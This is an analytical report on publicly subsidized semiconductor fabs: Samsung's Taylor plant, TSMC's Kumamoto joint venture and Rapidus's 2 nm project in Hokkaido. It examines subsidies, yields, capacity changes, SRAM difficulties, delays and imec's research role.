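Yield also depends on chip size, which a single percentage for a whole process does not show. Suppose defects fall at random on a wafer and 60 percent of small dies have none. A die four times as large works only if all four quarters are free of defects, which happens about 13 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Designers of large chips can raise this figure by including spare circuits. Still, a process that yields enough working phone processors may yield far too few working large data-center accelerators.

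Samsung can afford to keep trying because its memory business is very profitable. The company made a record operating profit of 89.5 trillion won ($62 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, more than its whole planned investment in Texas. Almost all of the profit came from chips, and Nam attributes the record to memory. An independent foundry with the same yields would be in much more trouble.

### Did the award keep the project alive?

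The order of events suggests that finding a customer mattered more to the Taylor project than getting a grant. Samsung had preliminary grant terms in April 2024 and a final award in December, but it was still holding the project back in July 2025. Within a year of Tesla signing, Samsung was moving equipment in. The award covers about an eighth of the planned investment, and Samsung also expected a tax credit of up to 25 percent of qualifying costs. Samsung would still have to pay more than 60 percent of the investment and cover any losses from running a fab with too few orders.

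Without the award, however, Samsung might have abandoned the fab before Tesla arrived. The company was earning much less then. The growth rates in Nam's report imply that its total operating profit in the second quarter of 2025 was about 4.7 trillion won, or $3.2 billion at the 2026 exchange rate, and that its chip division made less than a tenth of that. Canceling would have meant giving up a grant of up to $4.745 billion and the tax credit on anything Samsung never put into service, so waiting made more sense.

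The unfinished building was valuable to Tesla too. Samsung expects its second Taylor fab to reach mass production in 2030, about four years after groundbreaking. If the company had abandoned the first fab in 2024, it could not have offered Tesla American-made chips nearly as soon.

The weakness in this argument is that Samsung had already paid for much of the building, which gave it a reason to keep the project with or without the award. It started construction two years before the preliminary terms, although it may have been counting on a subsidy. NIST's project page doesn't show how much of the grant Samsung has received or when. There is good evidence that Tesla's order restarted the project, but only circumstantial evidence that the award kept Samsung from abandoning it.

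The award's terms limit what taxpayers could lose on an idle fab. NIST attaches commercial milestones to Samsung's grant, as it does to TSMC's, so Samsung would not have received the full $4.745 billion for a finished building with no customers. The same award covers Samsung's second fab, but when the company announced its construction schedule in July 2026, it cited demand growing faster than its advanced capacity.

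## TSMC in Kumamoto, Japan

In Kumamoto, a prefecture on the southern Japanese island of Kyushu, TSMC brought in likely customers as part-owners from the start, whereas Samsung started building in Taylor years before it found its main customer. The Kumamoto site belongs to Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), a joint venture that TSMC controls. In June 2022, the other shareholders were Sony's chip subsidiary, with less than 20 percent, and the car-parts maker Denso, with more than 10 percent. Toyota joined in February 2024, when the partners announced a second fab. METI put the shares after that round of investment at about 86.5 percent for TSMC, 6 percent for Sony, 5.5 percent for Denso and 2 percent for Toyota, so TSMC bears most of the private risk.

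### The two awards

On June 17, 2022, METI certified the first fab for a subsidy of up to 476 billion yen ($3.6 billion at the time), according to The Japan Times (2022). METI put the investment it would support at about $8.6 billion.

The second award, for up to 732 billion yen, came on February 24, 2024, the day TSMC celebrated the opening of the first fab. Inquirer's *Tokyo pledges a further $4.9 billion to help TSMC expand Japan production* converts this to $4.86 billion. The planned investment was about $13.9 billion, of which $12.2 billion was eligible for support. The two awards total up to about 1.2 trillion yen. Each could cover roughly 40 percent of the eligible investment, a little under the legal maximum of half.

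The ineligible $1.7 billion was for 40 nm production lines. Both of METI's certifications describe the subsidized chips as having wires whose centers are no more than 100 nanometers apart at the tightest point. Chips made at 28 nm meet that limit, but 40 nm chips presumably don't. Japan's program for "advanced" chips can therefore subsidize processes several generations behind the leading edge.

### What the first fab makes

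The first fab began mass production in late 2024, on schedule. Tseng, writing for Focus Taiwan, describes its products as 12 nm to 28 nm logic chips, mainly for cars and industrial equipment. METI expected most of the customers to be Japanese. Sony is the world's largest maker of image sensors, and a modern sensor uses a logic chip behind its light-sensitive layer to turn the signal into picture data. Neither these chips nor the ones carmakers need to control engines, brakes and screens require the newest process.

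These chips add almost nothing to AI computing capacity. Transistors at 28 nm are much larger than at 4 nm, so far fewer fit on a die, and each one uses more energy when it switches. A larger die can't make up the difference because lithography machines limit die size. Using many more small chips would take too much electricity and time because data would have to keep moving between them. The fab's processes don't need EUV machines, and TSMC would have to replace much of the equipment there to make accelerators at 3 nm or 4 nm.

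The first Kumamoto fab could still matter for machines that use AI. A 2026 Cabinet Secretariat plan for Kyushu's chip industry divides an intelligent robot into a "brain", which needs powerful GPUs and high-bandwidth memory, and a body, which needs image sensors and microcontrollers. The fab can help make parts for the body. It could also help prevent another shortage of car chips like the one during the pandemic.

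Demand has been disappointing so far. In December 2025, TrendForce relayed a report by Mirror Media, a Taiwanese magazine, that the fab's 28 nm operations were idle because carmakers were buying fewer chips. It also reported a loss of NT$6.2 billion (roughly $200 million) for JASM. "Idle" could mean a few production lines or most of the fab, so the report is weak evidence of how much capacity customers were using. New fabs also tend to lose money while they depreciate their equipment.

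TSMC's later decisions suggest that it had planned too much capacity. In October 2026, METI approved a smaller plan for the first fab, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). The fab will stop making 12 nm and 16 nm chips, its most advanced products. Its planned capacity will fall from 55,000 wafers a month to 45,000, all of them at 22 nm to 28 nm. Newtalk doesn't mention a matching cut in the subsidy.

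An earthquake in Kumamoto on July 28, 2026, also interrupted production when JASM stopped its first fab to check the equipment, according to CNA's *熊本地震 經長：台積電JASM一廠暫停進行設備檢查* (2026). Construction of the second fab had resumed by July 30. A week after the earthquake, TSMC had announced that JASM was operating normally again, according to Chiang's *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations* (2026).

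### The second fab's move to 3 nm

The second fab was originally going to make 6 nm and 12 nm chips, plus unsubsidized 40 nm chips. In February 2024, Toyota and its partners said JASM would start building the fab by the end of that year. METI expected the first shipments in the last quarter of 2027. Japan's industry minister said the chips could be used for AI and self-driving cars, although NVIDIA's leading data-center GPUs already used a 4 nm process.

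JASM missed the construction date for its second fab. Mirror Media reported that TSMC signed the deal for the fab and broke ground on October 24, 2025, still intending to make 6 nm chips there. TSMC's 6 nm lines in Taiwan were then running below 70 percent of capacity, and industry insiders warned that another 6 nm fab would deepen JASM's losses. The magazine reported that by late November TSMC had dropped the 6 nm plan and might go straight to 2 nm. TSMC did drop 6 nm, but the node it chose instead was not 2 nm.

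TSMC announced the change on February 5, 2026, when C.C. Wei told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that the fab would make 3 nm chips. The company attributed the decision to "strong demand driven by AI" in a statement quoted in Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy* (2026). Weak demand for older chips probably mattered too. TSMC was short of 3 nm capacity and had little reason to add 6 nm capacity when it couldn't fill what it had. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that TSMC is also converting some 5 nm capacity in its existing fabs to 3 nm.

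The subsidy was still undecided after the announcement. Five days later, METI minister Akazawa said the ministry would first ask TSMC how much it would invest and when production would start, and then examine the plan (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)*, 2026). Taiwan's economics ministry approved the change at the end of March. Talks with Japan about extra aid were still going on in April, according to *TSMC llevará chips de 3 nanómetros a Japón con una millonaria apuesta* (Rosero, 2026).

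METI announced its approval on October 16, 2026, which made the move to 3 nm official in Japan. Production is due to start in December 2028, about a year later than in the 2024 plan. Wei had told shareholders in June that the 2028 start was unchanged, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026), and the December date falls just within that year.

The table compares the original plans, which METI also summarized in October 2025, with the changes that Newtalk reports.

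| | Original plan | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab: nodes | 22/28 nm and 12/16 nm | 22–28 nm only |
| First fab: wafers a month | 55,000 | 45,000 |
| Second fab: nodes | 6 nm and 12 nm, plus 40 nm | 3 nm |
| Second fab: wafers a month | 48,000, or 63,000 with 40 nm | 6,000 in the first phase |
| Second fab: start | First shipment in October–December 2027 | Production in December 2028 |
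| Second fab: investment | $13.9 billion, including 40 nm | $17 billion in press reports; TSMC has not confirmed it |
| Second fab: maximum subsidy | 732 billion yen | No new total announced; METI is seeking money for fiscal 2027 |

METI said capacity had fallen so sharply because the fab would make higher-performance products. That explains part of the drop, since a 3 nm wafer goes through more steps and needs more expensive machines. But the first phase has only an eighth of the capacity in the old subsidized plan, while the reported investment has risen. The $17 billion figure comes from the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, as relayed in Reuters' *TSMC plans $17 billion investment in 3-nanometre chip production in Japan* (2026). TSMC declined to comment on it, according to a later Reuters story posted on SemiWiki. If TSMC spent the whole sum on 6,000 wafers a month, each unit of capacity would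 cost about eleven times as much as in the old plan, so the figure probably covers later phases too.

Taiwan's approval lists a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month, a figure that may include a later phase. Newtalk reports that the final capacity will depend on how much Japan pays. This puts TSMC in a strong bargaining position, because it has permission to start small and can wait for a better offer before expanding.

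The 732 billion yen award was for a different fab, so it is a poor guide to what Japan will eventually pay. TrendForce converts $17 billion to about 2.6 trillion yen. If all of that were eligible, a subsidy at the old rate of about 40 percent would be roughly 1 trillion yen, and one at the legal maximum of 50 percent would be 1.3 trillion yen. METI has included the money it needs in its budget request for fiscal 2027, which starts in April 2027, so any increase had been requested but not awarded as of early December 2026. Because Japan pays its fab grants in arrears, most of the original 732 billion yen is presumably still unpaid.

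The second fab could make processors for AI accelerators, which the first cannot. It will add little capacity at first, since its initial 6,000 wafers a month are about an eighth of Samsung's goal for Taylor. It will also start after 3 nm production has begun in Arizona and at the new Tainan fab, which is due to open in the first half of 2028.

Some of the 3 nm output may not go into data centers. TSMC named no customers in its statement. According to Focus Taiwan, Takaichi spoke of AI robots and self-driving vehicles, products that fit the businesses of JASM's shareholders. The largest designers of data-center accelerators, which are American, could order from Kumamoto, but the 2024 plan had no packaging plant. Unless TSMC adds one, it will have to ship accelerator wafers elsewhere for packaging, as it does from Phoenix.

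### Why Kumamoto was faster than Phoenix

JASM's first fab in Kumamoto kept to its original schedule and was in mass production by the end of 2024, about two years and eight months after JASM began investing in it in April 2022. The first Arizona fab also began volume production in late 2024, but took more than three years.

The simplest explanation is that the Kumamoto fab was easier to build. TSMC had been making 28 nm chips for more than a decade, and the process has fewer steps than 4 nm and doesn't use EUV. In Phoenix, TSMC had to install some of the most complicated machines in the industry at a location where it had never run a fab.

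Kumamoto also had experienced chip workers. Sony already made image sensors there, and Kyushu has other chipmakers and a major wafer supplier. JASM planned to fill the 1,700 jobs at its first fab with 300 people from Taiwan, 200 from Sony and 1,200 local hires. In Arizona, TSMC complained of a shortage of experienced equipment installers. JASM's figures cover permanent staff rather than installers, so the comparison is inexact, but a nearby partner that could lend 200 experienced workers must have helped.

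The speed of government decisions may have played a part. METI certified the first fab about two months after investment began, while TSMC waited until November 2024 for its final American award. In its plan for the second fab, JASM praises Japan's speed in both subsidy decisions and construction, but it had good reason to praise the ministry because it was applying for 732 billion yen. The late American award also doesn't explain the shortage of installers.

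The second fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto will allow a fairer comparison because both will make 3 nm chips. TSMC had started building the Arizona fab by December 2022 and is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar, so construction to production will take at least four and a half years. Kumamoto's schedule allows a little over three years from groundbreaking. If TSMC meets both dates, the node can't account for the whole difference in build times between the two countries. Kumamoto would still have an advantage because its first phase is small and TSMC will have fewer machines to install.

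### Jobs, suppliers and water

The partners expected the two fabs to create more than 3,400 jobs directly. JASM planned to hire about 2,400 of those workers locally and bring about 800 from Taiwan. TSMC has since cut the planned capacity of both fabs, so the eventual total may be lower.

Wang (2026) reports in *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* that chip output in Kyushu has risen by 60 percent during TSMC's expansion, and that investment and hiring have also risen sharply. Other companies make chips on the island, so not all of the increase came from JASM. Wang also finds that local companies have won only a limited share of the new spending.

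JASM aims to buy at least half of its indirect materials, the supplies that don't become part of the chips, from a "local supply chain". Its 2024 plan defines this as companies located in Japan that manufacture or process goods there, including foreign-owned ones, so JASM could meet the target without buying anything from a Kumamoto firm. It promises only to use local businesses as much as possible for services such as catering, security and cleaning.

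Residents have also had to consider the fabs' effect on groundwater, because chipmaking uses large amounts of very pure water. In the 2024 plan, JASM promised to explain its wastewater treatment and groundwater conservation to local people and publish a summary online. The plan sets no limit on the fabs' water use.

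## Rapidus in Chitose, Hokkaido

Rapidus had no fab, no manufacturing process and no customers when a group of Japanese companies set it up in 2022, whereas TSMC and Samsung were already among the world's leading chipmakers when they took government money for their new fabs. Its backers included Toyota, Sony, NTT and SoftBank, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). They initially invested only 7.3 billion yen, according to the company (Rapidus, 2026). Rapidus planned to mass-produce 2 nm chips in Chitose within five years, using technology from IBM and the Belgian research institute imec.

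### A fab for small, fast orders

Most fabs process wafers one at a time in some steps and in batches in others, such as heating and cleaning. Rapidus intends to process wafers one at a time in every step and to move them between machines with a new transport system, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, a summary of the company's business plan. Wafers then don't have to wait for a batch to fill, and engineers get measurements from each wafer and can adjust a machine before the next wafer arrives.

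The company hopes this will attract designers of custom chips, who may want a modest number of wafers quickly. In 2024, a magazine published by the Government of Japan compared the promised gain in speed to taking a bullet train instead of a slow one. But Tom's Hardware points out that some machines process fewer wafers an hour when they handle them one at a time, and that the equipment is more complex and expensive. Large orders may therefore take longer and cost more, even if small ones finish sooner.

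Speed also matters for yield, which improves with practice. TSMC runs far more wafers than a start-up can, but Rapidus is betting that finishing each trial run sooner will make up for some of that gap. METI's summary says shorter trials should raise transistor performance and yield enough to win customers before production starts.

Rapidus is due to start production between October 2027 and March 2028, the second half of Japan's fiscal 2027. It then plans to expand output about fourfold within a year, according to Wang's *Rapidus aims for 2nm ramp in FY2027 with fourfold capacity boost*. Tom's Hardware gives the expanded capacity as 25,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting capacity of around 6,000. The expanded capacity would be half of Samsung's goal for Taylor.

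Rapidus wants to introduce a new node every two or three years after that, beginning with 1.4 nm. It expects positive operating cash flow from about fiscal 2029. METI's summary puts the investment at more than 4 trillion yen for 2 nm and at least 3 trillion yen for the next generation. Rapidus had previously expected to need about 5 trillion yen in total, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025).

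### The research money, year by year

Almost all the public money so far has paid for state-commissioned research. METI approves a plan and a spending ceiling for each fiscal year, which in Japan starts in April. Since 2024 it has funded two projects, a "front-end" project for making circuits on wafers and a "back-end" project for packaging and testing. The table combines two METI announcements, both titled *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2024 and 2026). All sums are ceilings in billions of yen.

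| Fiscal year | Front-end | Back-end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70.0 | – | 70.0 |
| 2023 | 260.0 | – | 260.0 |
| 2024 | 536.5 | 53.5 | 590.0 |
| 2025 | 675.5 | 127.0 | 802.5 |
| 2026 | 514.1 | 117.4 | 631.5 |
| **Total** | **2,056.1** | **297.9** | **2,354.0** |

With the first 70 billion yen, Rapidus chose the Chitose site, ordered an EUV machine and drew up specifications for its production system.

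METI approved the 2023 plan on April 25, 2023, with funding of up to 260 billion yen. The money was for foundation work on a pilot line, a small production line for developing the process. It also covered sending researchers to IBM's laboratory in Albany, New York, joining imec's core research program, and developing equipment for fast production. The construction company Kajima was to start building in September 2023 and finish in January 2025, according to e-kensin, a construction trade publication.

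The April 2024 approval more than doubled the annual ceiling, to 590 billion yen. Of this, 536.5 billion was for finishing the building, starting up the cleanroom and installing EUV and other machines in time to run the line in April 2025. The other 53.5 billion yen started Rapidus's packaging project with a national research institute and the University of Tokyo. They are developing ways to connect chips on square panels 600 millimeters across and to stack chips, as well as tests that pick out the good dies before assembly. At the time of the approval, about 100 Rapidus engineers were working in Albany.

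The largest funding approval, on March 31, 2025, took the total to 1.72 trillion yen, The Japan Times reported. On April 11, 2026, METI announced a funding ceiling for fiscal 2026 worth $3.96 billion, according to Reuters' *Japan approves additional $4 billion for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). By then, Rapidus's main tasks were to release a process design kit and reduce defects on the pilot line.

### Reconciling the totals

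News reports in 2026 put Rapidus's total funding at 2.354 trillion yen, about 2.6 trillion yen or 424.95 billion yen. All three figures are correct, but they overlap. The smallest is the company's share capital, which Rapidus reported after the state bought more shares in June. TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) attributes the 2.6 trillion yen figure to the public broadcaster NHK. The table breaks the totals down in billions of yen.

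| | Government money | Share capital |
|---|---|---|
| Research support, fiscal 2022–2026 | 2,354 | – |
| Shares bought by the state agency IPA | 250 | 250 |
| Shares bought by other investors | – | 174.95 |
| **Total** | **2,604** | **424.95** |

The 2.6 trillion yen and 424.95 billion yen figures both include the state's 250 billion yen. With that amount counted only once, approved research support and all share capital total about 2.78 trillion yen.

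TechNews overstates how much the government has paid so far by describing the 2.6 trillion yen as already provided. IPA has paid its 250 billion yen, but the research figures are ceilings. Fiscal 2026 runs until the end of March 2027, so some of that year's 631.5 billion yen is probably still unspent.

METI reported that 32 companies invested 167.6 billion yen in Rapidus in February 2026, more than the roughly 130 billion it had expected from private investors in fiscal 2025. One of the 32 is the government-owned Development Bank of Japan, so the private share is somewhat smaller than the total. Rapidus wants to raise about 1 trillion yen in all from private shareholders and has about a sixth of that.

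In October 2026, METI disclosed that it wanted to buy another 400 billion yen of Rapidus shares through fiscal 2029, according to *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026), a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News. On August 31, it had requested 150 billion yen for fiscal 2027, along with tax relief for Rapidus. It hopes to request another 150 billion for fiscal 2028 and 100 billion for fiscal 2029. That would bring the state's shareholding to 650 billion yen. The purchases are meant to reassure banks, since a company with more share capital can absorb larger losses before its lenders lose anything.

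The government is considering about 300 billion yen more in research support for fiscal 2027. If Parliament funds all of it, direct government support will reach about 3.3 trillion yen. That total doesn't include loan guarantees or the state-owned plant and equipment that the government may exchange for shares.

### Votes and vetoes

The state has paid for well over half of Rapidus's share capital, but it normally has only 11.5 percent of the votes because most of its shares carry no vote, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt invests more in chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). METI's rule lets IPA hold one percentage point more than the largest private shareholder, enough to rank first. METI wants managers to be able to decide quickly and worries that obvious state control could put off foreign customers and lenders.

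If Rapidus gets into serious trouble and talks with management fail to fix it, IPA can convert its non-voting shares into voting ones. METI is aiming for the two-thirds majority needed to pass special resolutions, or as close to that as possible. After the June 2026 investment, the state could reach only about 60 percent, so it would still need the support of some private shareholders to force through a rescue plan.

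How the 400 billion yen plan affects the state's potential voting share depends on private investors. Assuming every share costs the same, if IPA's holding rises to 650 billion yen and nobody else invests, the state could hold nearly 80 percent of the votes by converting its shares. If Rapidus also reaches its target of 1 trillion yen from private shareholders, the state's maximum falls to about 40 percent. The state would then be unable to take a majority in an emergency, although by that point it might not need one.

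The golden share gives the state a veto regardless of the size of its stake. The veto also covers changes to the company's articles and its dissolution, but the state can't use it to make anyone fund the company. IPA's shares otherwise have the same price, dividends and claim on remaining assets as private investors' shares, so taxpayers would not be repaid ahead of other shareholders if Rapidus failed.

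### From transistors to memory

Until the summer of 2026, Rapidus met most of its public technical targets. It started its pilot line in April 2025, and that July it made its first 2 nm transistors there and confirmed that they worked. They are "gate-all-around" transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side, giving better control at very small sizes. Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not say how many working chips the first wafers had produced, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025).

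Rapidus sent selected customers an early version of its design kit in December 2025. In April 2026, METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026) described research on the 2 nm process as on schedule, and The Nation's *Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* reported Koike as saying the company was on track to meet its quality and yield targets. Outside experts reviewed the work before METI approved the 2026 funding, but Rapidus has published no yield figure, so the public can't check these assessments.

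In November 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Rapidus had still not made a working cell of SRAM (static random-access memory), the fast memory inside a processor. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026), which relays the report, says the company needed to solve this by the summer to stay on schedule and is therefore at least several months behind. A long delay could weaken public support and push back the company's stock market listing, according to 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026).

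Rapidus replied that it was still working toward production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that details of its research were confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). The article does not quote Rapidus denying the memory problem.

Shilov (2026) says in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that combining transistors into memory cells is considerably harder than making them work individually. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit with six transistors. Four of them form a loop that holds the bit, and two connect it to the rest of the chip. The connecting transistors must be weak enough that reading the cell doesn't flip the bit, but strong enough to flip it when the chip writes new data. Small differences between neighboring transistors can upset this balance, so a cell can fail even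 if each of its transistors works well in a separate test.

The problem is much worse because an advanced processor can have hundreds of millions of cells. If a chip has 300 million cells and one in 100 million fails, the average chip has three bad cells, and only about one chip in twenty has none. Designers add spare cells to replace a few bad ones, but spares aren't enough if failures are common. Testing a memory array also reveals the worst transistors, which engineers can leave out when they present results for individual transistors.

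Samsung's history suggests that a chip without SRAM is much easier to make. The company announced volume production of gate-all-around chips early, but SemiAnalysis found that the product was a small bitcoin-mining chip with no SRAM. AI accelerators need SRAM to store data so that they read from slower external memory less often.

### Two design kits and a delay for AI chips

On December 3, 2026, Nikkei reported that Rapidus would not mass-produce high-performance AI chips until fiscal 2028 (which starts in April 2028) or later. Standard chips are still due in the second half of fiscal 2027. The Chinese newspaper Global Times describes the report in detail in *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026).

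The delay comes from the process design kits. Rapidus had planned to release two during fiscal 2026, one for cars and robots and the other for AI data centers. Foundries often offer several kits for one node because low-power chips need different circuits from high-speed ones. Both Rapidus kits use the 2 nm process, but the high-performance one has more complex circuit structures and now needs major changes. It will arrive around 2028, while the standard kit could be ready in early 2027, according to 新浪财经's *日本Rapidus公司将推迟高端AI芯片的大规模生产* (2026).

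Rapidus confirmed the delay to Reuters the same day. A spokesperson said that AI was developing at remarkable speed and that potential customers were asking for more demanding chips. An executive gave Nikkei the same explanation, that "customer demands continue to grow", according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026). 凤凰网科技, relaying Reuters, reports that the company had originally planned a single kit for all customers, whereas Nikkei describes two kits from the start. Either way, Rapidus had meant to serve both groups of customers at once and will now do so in stages.

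The company's explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Nikkei also reported that improvements to on-chip memory were well behind schedule and that Rapidus had trouble with the techniques it needs for stable production. AI chip designers want large amounts of fast SRAM, so rising demands and slow progress on memory may be largely the same problem. Nikkei's wording suggests that the memory cells perform poorly, whereas Bloomberg's sources said that none worked. Rapidus may have made progress between the two reports, or the sources may have applied different standards.

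Standard chips need SRAM too. If the cells still don't work reliably in early 2027, the remaining target is also at risk, because customers can't finish a processor design without dependable memory.

The delay also means Rapidus can serve customers in cars and robots before it can serve designers of custom chips for AI data centers. According to METI's summary of the business plan, Rapidus would first seek orders from those designers and later expand to cars and robots.

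### Customers

METI reported that in April 2026 Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies and had given about ten of them rough price quotes. In July, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that none had committed to buying chips in volume.

Rapidus's firmest business comes from Japan. Canon has ordered image processors for digital cameras, and Fujitsu plans to have Rapidus make an AI chip on the 1.4 nm process, according to TrendForce. That process is due around 2029. Fujitsu and IBM Japan also have state-funded projects to design 2 nm-class chips, which TrendForce expects Rapidus to manufacture. NEDO is contributing about 76 billion yen to AI chip design, The Nation reports.

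These orders are weak evidence of independent demand. Canon and Fujitsu bought Rapidus shares in February 2026, and the government is paying for some of the designs as well as the fab. Cameras are also a small market compared with phones or data centers. An order from a large foreign company with no stake in Rapidus would be more convincing.

In April 2025, Nikkei reported that Rapidus was in talks with Apple and Google (Reuters, *Japan's Rapidus in talks with Apple, Google to mass-produce chips, Nikkei reports*). Koike said tension between the United States and China was making customers want another supplier. James's finding in July 2026 suggests that the talks had not yet led to a volume order. TrendForce reports that Rapidus was due to start making test chips from customers' own designs by the end of 2026.

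### The case for and against

The best argument for Rapidus is that customers have few alternatives to TSMC and demand is growing faster than supply. In 2025, Rapidus estimated that the supply of 2 nm chips would fall 10 to 30 percent short of demand in 2030. Rapidus benefits from forecasting a large shortfall, but METI says other analyses found a similar one. Designers of custom AI chips have since signed more long-term deals. In June 2026, METI cited Meta's agreement with Broadcom, which runs to 2029, and Anthropic's purchases of computing capacity based on Google's and Amazon's chips. But TSMC has expanded its plans since the 2025 estimate, so the shortfall may be smaller.

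In a shortage, Rapidus could sell chips without matching TSMC if its yield were acceptable and it offered a lower price or faster delivery. Press reports put its planned price at about $20,000 a wafer, within the range Epoch AI estimates for TSMC's older 3 nm process. Packaging could also help. Design & Reuse reports that Rapidus has a packaging pilot line in a Seiko Epson plant in Chitose. Rapidus could eventually make and package an AI chip in the same city, which TSMC can't yet do in Phoenix.

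Rapidus went from an empty site to working 2 nm transistors in less than two years, which many in the industry had doubted it could do. It is also the only candidate for a government that wants an advanced chipmaker under Japanese control, since TSMC controls the Kumamoto fabs.

Timing is the first argument against Rapidus. TSMC began 2 nm production in December 2025, and Global Times reports that TSMC has been making 2 nm chips for Apple in steady volume since the summer of 2026. Rapidus's high-performance chips will arrive at least two years and four months after TSMC's start. TSMC plans to begin production of the next generation in 2028, so the fastest AI chips may already be moving to a newer node by the time Rapidus can make them.

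A low wafer price is little help to customers if the yield is poor, and they would also have to redo their designs for a supplier that has never delivered in volume.

Even at full capacity, the fab would take years to pay for itself. At $20,000 each, 25,000 wafers a month would bring in $6 billion a year, or about 950 billion yen at the June 2026 exchange rate. The planned investment in 2 nm is more than four times that, and the company also has to pay for staff, materials and electricity. At the starting capacity of around 6,000 wafers a month, it would bring in less than a quarter as much. Tom's Hardware warns that a fab with too few orders would use up its capital quickly.

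横山 (2026) writes in *〈政府出資は4000億円へ〉国の強力支援を正当化する｢究極の顧客｣､ラピダスが挑む2ナノ半導体量産化という高い山* that Rapidus has yet to win the private sector's full confidence and that financing and finding customers are high barriers. Samsung can cover foundry losses with profits from memory, but Rapidus has no other business.

So far, Rapidus seems more likely to produce some 2 nm chips than to become a significant supplier of AI accelerators this decade. The SRAM reports rely on unnamed sources, but the company has confirmed the delay to its AI chips, which were central to its business plan. In June 2026, METI repeated that the project must succeed, so the ministry is unlikely to withdraw over a delay of about a year.

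METI's next funding decision will come at about the same time as Rapidus's next technical deadline. METI's target for fiscal 2026 is for Rapidus to release "the PDK" for 2 nm design. The target does not distinguish between the two versions of the kit, so Rapidus could meet it with the standard version alone. That version is due in early 2027, shortly before the start of the fiscal year for which METI has requested the next 150 billion yen.

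## imec, IBM and the research behind Rapidus

IBM developed the transistor design for the 2 nm process that Rapidus is trying to bring into production. Rapidus turned to imec, a research institute in Leuven, Belgium, for help with individual manufacturing techniques. Japan is therefore paying for a fab that it controls but that runs on foreign technology. How much that matters depends on what each partner supplies and on how much of chipmaking a newcomer can learn from others.

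### A research fab that competitors share

imec is a public-interest foundation with support from the Flemish government. It had revenue of 941 million euros in 2023, according to imec, and now employs more than 6,000 people. It develops manufacturing techniques years before chipmakers need them and leaves volume production to the chipmakers.

The cleanroom at imec in Leuven covers more than 12,000 square meters and includes a pilot line for full-size 300 mm wafers. Chipmakers, equipment and materials suppliers, start-ups and universities work there alongside imec's researchers, according to imec (2026). In February 2026, the institute opened an extension for NanoIC, a European pilot line for processes beyond 2 nm, and expected to receive ASML's newest type of EUV machine the following month.

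Competitors share this line because early research is expensive and much of it fails. Ten companies that want to know whether a new material works can split the cost of one experiment. Each company then develops its own production process and keeps the details secret. Equipment makers also benefit because they can try out a machine in front of several future customers.

The Core Partner Program, which dates from 2005, is imec's closest form of membership. In *Rapidus, Japan's new chip manufacturer, joins imec's Core Partner Program*, Hall (2023) reports that Koike, Rapidus's president, said the program would give the company access to imec's technologies, pilot line and network of partners. Luc Van den hove, then imec's chief executive, promised help with the "key building blocks" of 2 nm production. Even with these, a chipmaker still has to combine hundreds of steps into a complete process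 in which no step damages the work of an earlier one.

Membership also gives Rapidus little advantage over its competitors. Hall lists TSMC, Samsung and Intel among the other core partners, along with GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that doesn't make leading-edge chips. These companies have had very different results, so access to imec can't explain why some leading-edge chipmakers succeed and others struggle. It may still be necessary, and a newcomer without it would start even further behind.

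### From a memorandum to a small team in Sapporo

Rapidus and imec signed a memorandum of cooperation in Tokyo on December 6, 2022, a few months after Rapidus was founded. Japan's industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, and the head of the Flemish government, Jan Jambon, endorsed it. METI's *Minister Nishimura Attends the Signing Ceremony of the MOC* (2022) describes mostly tentative terms. The two sides "intend" to run joint projects on EUV lithography and other key processes. Rapidus "may" send engineers to imec for training, and imec is "willing to consider" a research team in Japan to help plan long-term research.

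Rapidus joined the Core Partner Program four months later, in April 2023, with METI's research money covering its participation. Setting up imec's team in Japan took much longer. In March 2024, a Government of Japan magazine reported that imec had "already decided" to set up a base near the Rapidus plant, but some time later imec was still advertising for someone to create the team. The advertisement, *R&D manager*, says only that imec "wishes to establish" one.

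On November 7, 2024, imec signed a separate agreement with Hokkaido University, in Sapporo. According to the university, the two would explore joint research and training, focusing on finding uses for 2 nm chips. This addresses a weakness for Rapidus, which needs Japanese companies to want such chips. However, the agreement committed the two sides only to looking for opportunities.

In November 2026, imec announced that it was setting up a research base on the university's campus in Hokkaido. Evertiq's *Imec sets up first R&D base in Japan, in Hokkaido* (2026) describes it as imec's first in Japan, where it previously had only an office. METI is backing the project. imec is still building the team, and intends to have about 15 researchers and engineers there within five years, according to Design & Reuse's *Imec expands research presence in Hokkaido*. That would be about 0.25% of imec's current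 workforce.

According to Evertiq, the university's president said that joint projects on chip packaging and medical uses of AI started in 2026 and that graduate students had begun training at imec.

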